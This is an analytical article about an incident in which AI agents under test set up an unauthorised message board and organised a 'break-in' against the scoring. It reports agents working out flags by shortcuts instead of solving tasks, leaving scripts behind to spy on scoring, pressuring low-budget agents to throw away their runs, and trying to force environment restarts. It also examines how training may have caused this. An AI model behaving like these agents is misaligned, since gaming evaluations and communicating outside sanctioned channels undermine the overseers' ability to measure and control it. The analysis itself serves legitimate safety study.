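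It is also hard to tell how much the organisation depended on its leaders. None of the eleven agents classified as the most important coordinators of the break-in was still running by the early hours of 12 July, and activity on the board fell sharply. However, many ordinary agents stopped at the same time, probably because some outside process shut them down.

### Recruiters and volunteers

Some experiments could inform the group only if an agent risked its own run. Agents normally learned nothing about the scoring because they stopped running once they had submitted an answer. An agent called 49903 suggested that a submitting agent could leave behind a script that would report to the message board during scoring. The submitting agent would never see the result, and it could fail its task if the script malfunctioned.

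Several agents near the end of their budgets tried 49903's idea. When its turn came, 49903 estimated that its more ambitious version carried a substantial risk and little benefit, and removed its script minutes before submitting. Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents free-riding on the work of others, but this decision comes close, since 49903 left the risk of trying its idea to its peers.

PHASEONE[big] later revived the project and told a series of agents to recruit volunteers. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. At least half a dozen agents gave technical help to one volunteer, URI23816B, and its script reported part of what the group wanted to know.

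Recruiters could be insistent. An agent called KAM1196A promised to take part in an experiment that would probably ruin its run, then tried to put it off for two hours. The recruiter told it that its score was already worthless, that the result would help hundreds of others, and that it should keep its promise. KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget but that fairness and the expected total benefit favoured taking part, and it apparently did so.

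Suppose a volunteer has a probability *p* of passing its own task, and its experiment would raise the probability of passing by δ for each of *n* other agents. The experiment raises the expected number of passes if

*n*δ > *p*.

With 300 other agents and a δ of one percentage point, the group gains three passes on average, which is more than any volunteer could lose, so an agent on a team with a shared reward should accept. But these agents had separate tasks and scores, so an agent that cared only about its own score should have refused whenever *p* was above zero.

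The recruiters also argued that *p* was practically zero. Many agents had seen their flag through a shortcut and believed that the scoring system would disqualify them for it, which they called being "poisoned". An agent that believes it has already failed has nothing to lose by helping others, so its consent is only weak evidence of altruism. EARLY[big] concluded that its own prospects might already be close to zero.

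On 9 July, agent 53927 announced that it would try to force its environment to restart, and it never posted again. Within about ten minutes, the others had decided that it was permanently lost and warned everyone not to repeat the attempt. In another project, seven agents stopped running within five minutes, and an agent told the rest to abandon the experiment it blamed for the stoppages.

### Were the agents practically identical?

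Most of the agents ran on the same model, an internal OpenAI research model. It powered about 95% of the agents in the break-in and about 90% of those in a set of transcripts selected for contact with the board. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

It is misleading as a description of the agents, which had different tasks, budgets and starting times and had each read different messages. Like Avalon's specialists, they could take on different roles while running on the same model, but their differences came from their circumstances rather than from written job descriptions.

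PHASEONE10841 and PHASEONE[big] come closest to a controlled comparison, since they had the same task and probably ran on the same model. They differed mainly in when they started and how much budget they had left, and the one with less time handed its work to the one with more. Recruiters preferred short-lived agents as volunteers. Neither pattern required one agent to be more capable than another.

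The first message was so short that an outsider could hardly have understood it, but agents often understood such messages immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents shared implicit context because they were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. This similarity could also explain why two agents invented the mailbox independently.

During the break-in, more than 90% of 533 agents that had already been on the board joined in, at least briefly. Among people, such agreement might suggest a persuasive leader or strong social pressure, but these agents were copies of one model, so a single shared tendency might explain most of their choices. Still, OpenAI quotes agents that read the board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part. Many others expressed similar doubts and carried on.

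### Days of work without a better score

OpenAI says that none of this improved the agents' scores. Within an hour of the first message, one agent had suggested how to work out the flags without solving the tasks, and another later confirmed that the method worked. But the agents had read a paper about the test and believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the flags, which OpenAI's version did not do. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags they had already worked out.

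The board's first exchanges could therefore have helped the agents to pass, though only by cheating. PHASEONE[big] then arrived and built an organisation to get around a check that did not exist. The "poisoned" volunteers could have passed with the flags they knew, so they had more to lose than they thought. The recruiter had apparently asked KAM1196A to submit a deliberately wrong answer.

The structure was a side effect of the agents trying to raise their scores, but it did not raise them. The division of labour in the two-job game, by contrast, persists because it earns reward. The agents got no feedback on their scores while they were working, so they could not discover that their organisation was pointless, and they kept it going because they shared a mistaken belief that it helped.

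The group accomplished things a single agent could not have, such as learning about the scoring from agents that had already finished. But Wijk and colleagues find it hard to say how much of the coordination helped the agents' aims and how much distracted from them. Agents also spread bad information quickly. After their environments had restarted in several waves, one agent thought it had found a regular interval between waves and persuaded others to rush their experiments before the next one, which did not come at the predicted time.

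### Impossible tasks and agents that did not give up

The simplest cause is that many agents had no legitimate way to succeed. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. If this figure counts each task once, an unsolved task was

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

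times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. PHASEONE10841's first message fits the pattern, since it asked for help with a task it considered impossible.

Agents with harder tasks may be more likely to take part partly because they run for longer. An agent that solves its task stops, while an agent with an impossible task keeps exploring and has more opportunities to come across the board. OpenAI also found that agents that could use more reasoning were more likely to take part. Comparing agents that had worked for equally long on solvable and unsolvable tasks would help distinguish the effect of frustration from that of having more time to find the board.

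Difficulty and time do not explain why the agents turned to one another, since an agent with an impossible task could also search alone or copy what others had found without contributing. Unlike the selfish learners in the settlement game of Yaman and colleagues, agents on the message board regularly did work that brought them no direct benefit, and they rarely traded favours explicitly.

### What the model had learned in training

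OpenAI believes that its internal research model generalised from training tasks that allowed collaboration to tasks where it was supposed to work alone. The company had trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents. In some training tasks, the model can delegate work to other agents and exchange messages with them through an official tool.

A review of past training runs supports part of this account. In rare cases, agents without the official tool left notes in shared systems, often as reminders to themselves. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not alone and began to reply. On 12 May, for example, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a message asking others to upload it. Some of this behaviour was associated with success, and training then reinforced it.

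In one run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This would be expected if training rewarded useful exchanges. However, OpenAI does not report a comparable run without the collaboration tool, so rewards for getting around obstacles of any kind might have produced the same increase.

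Wijk and colleagues mention that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards. Those companies may also train their models to collaborate, or a model's earlier training on human text may be enough to give it the idea. That text almost certainly supplied much of the organisation's vocabulary. Human engineers already use mailboxes, owners, vetoes and digital signatures, so the agents only had to recognise when they needed these practices and get others to adopt them.

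The timing is another reason to doubt that the July agents started from nothing. OpenAI wiped an earlier board on 6 July while rebuilding the service that held it, so the new agents could not read the old messages. But according to OpenAI, the research model had been in training while an earlier unintended board was in use, and rewards from that period could have made it more inclined to look for other agents.

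This account of the causes rests mainly on OpenAI's analysis. The agreed scope of the outside investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and the investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) questions these limits and why OpenAI did not preserve about 10% of the agents' logs. The missing logs matter less for the history of the board, because Wijk and colleagues could trace nearly all of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their transcripts.

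Nobody has rerun the July test from the same starting point, so it is unknown how often a PHASEONE[big] would appear. Some parts of the history did recur. Agents had used improvised boards in May and June, and in July they founded two within hours of each other. In a transcript from 26 June, an agent already describes another as coordinating. These cases involve related models with partly shared training, so they are not independent, but they suggest that boards form readily under such conditions. The recruiters and the signatures have not been seen to recur from a fresh start. To find out what they depend on, OpenAI would have to repeat the test in a secure setting, once with only solvable tasks and once with a model that had never trained with the collaboration tool.
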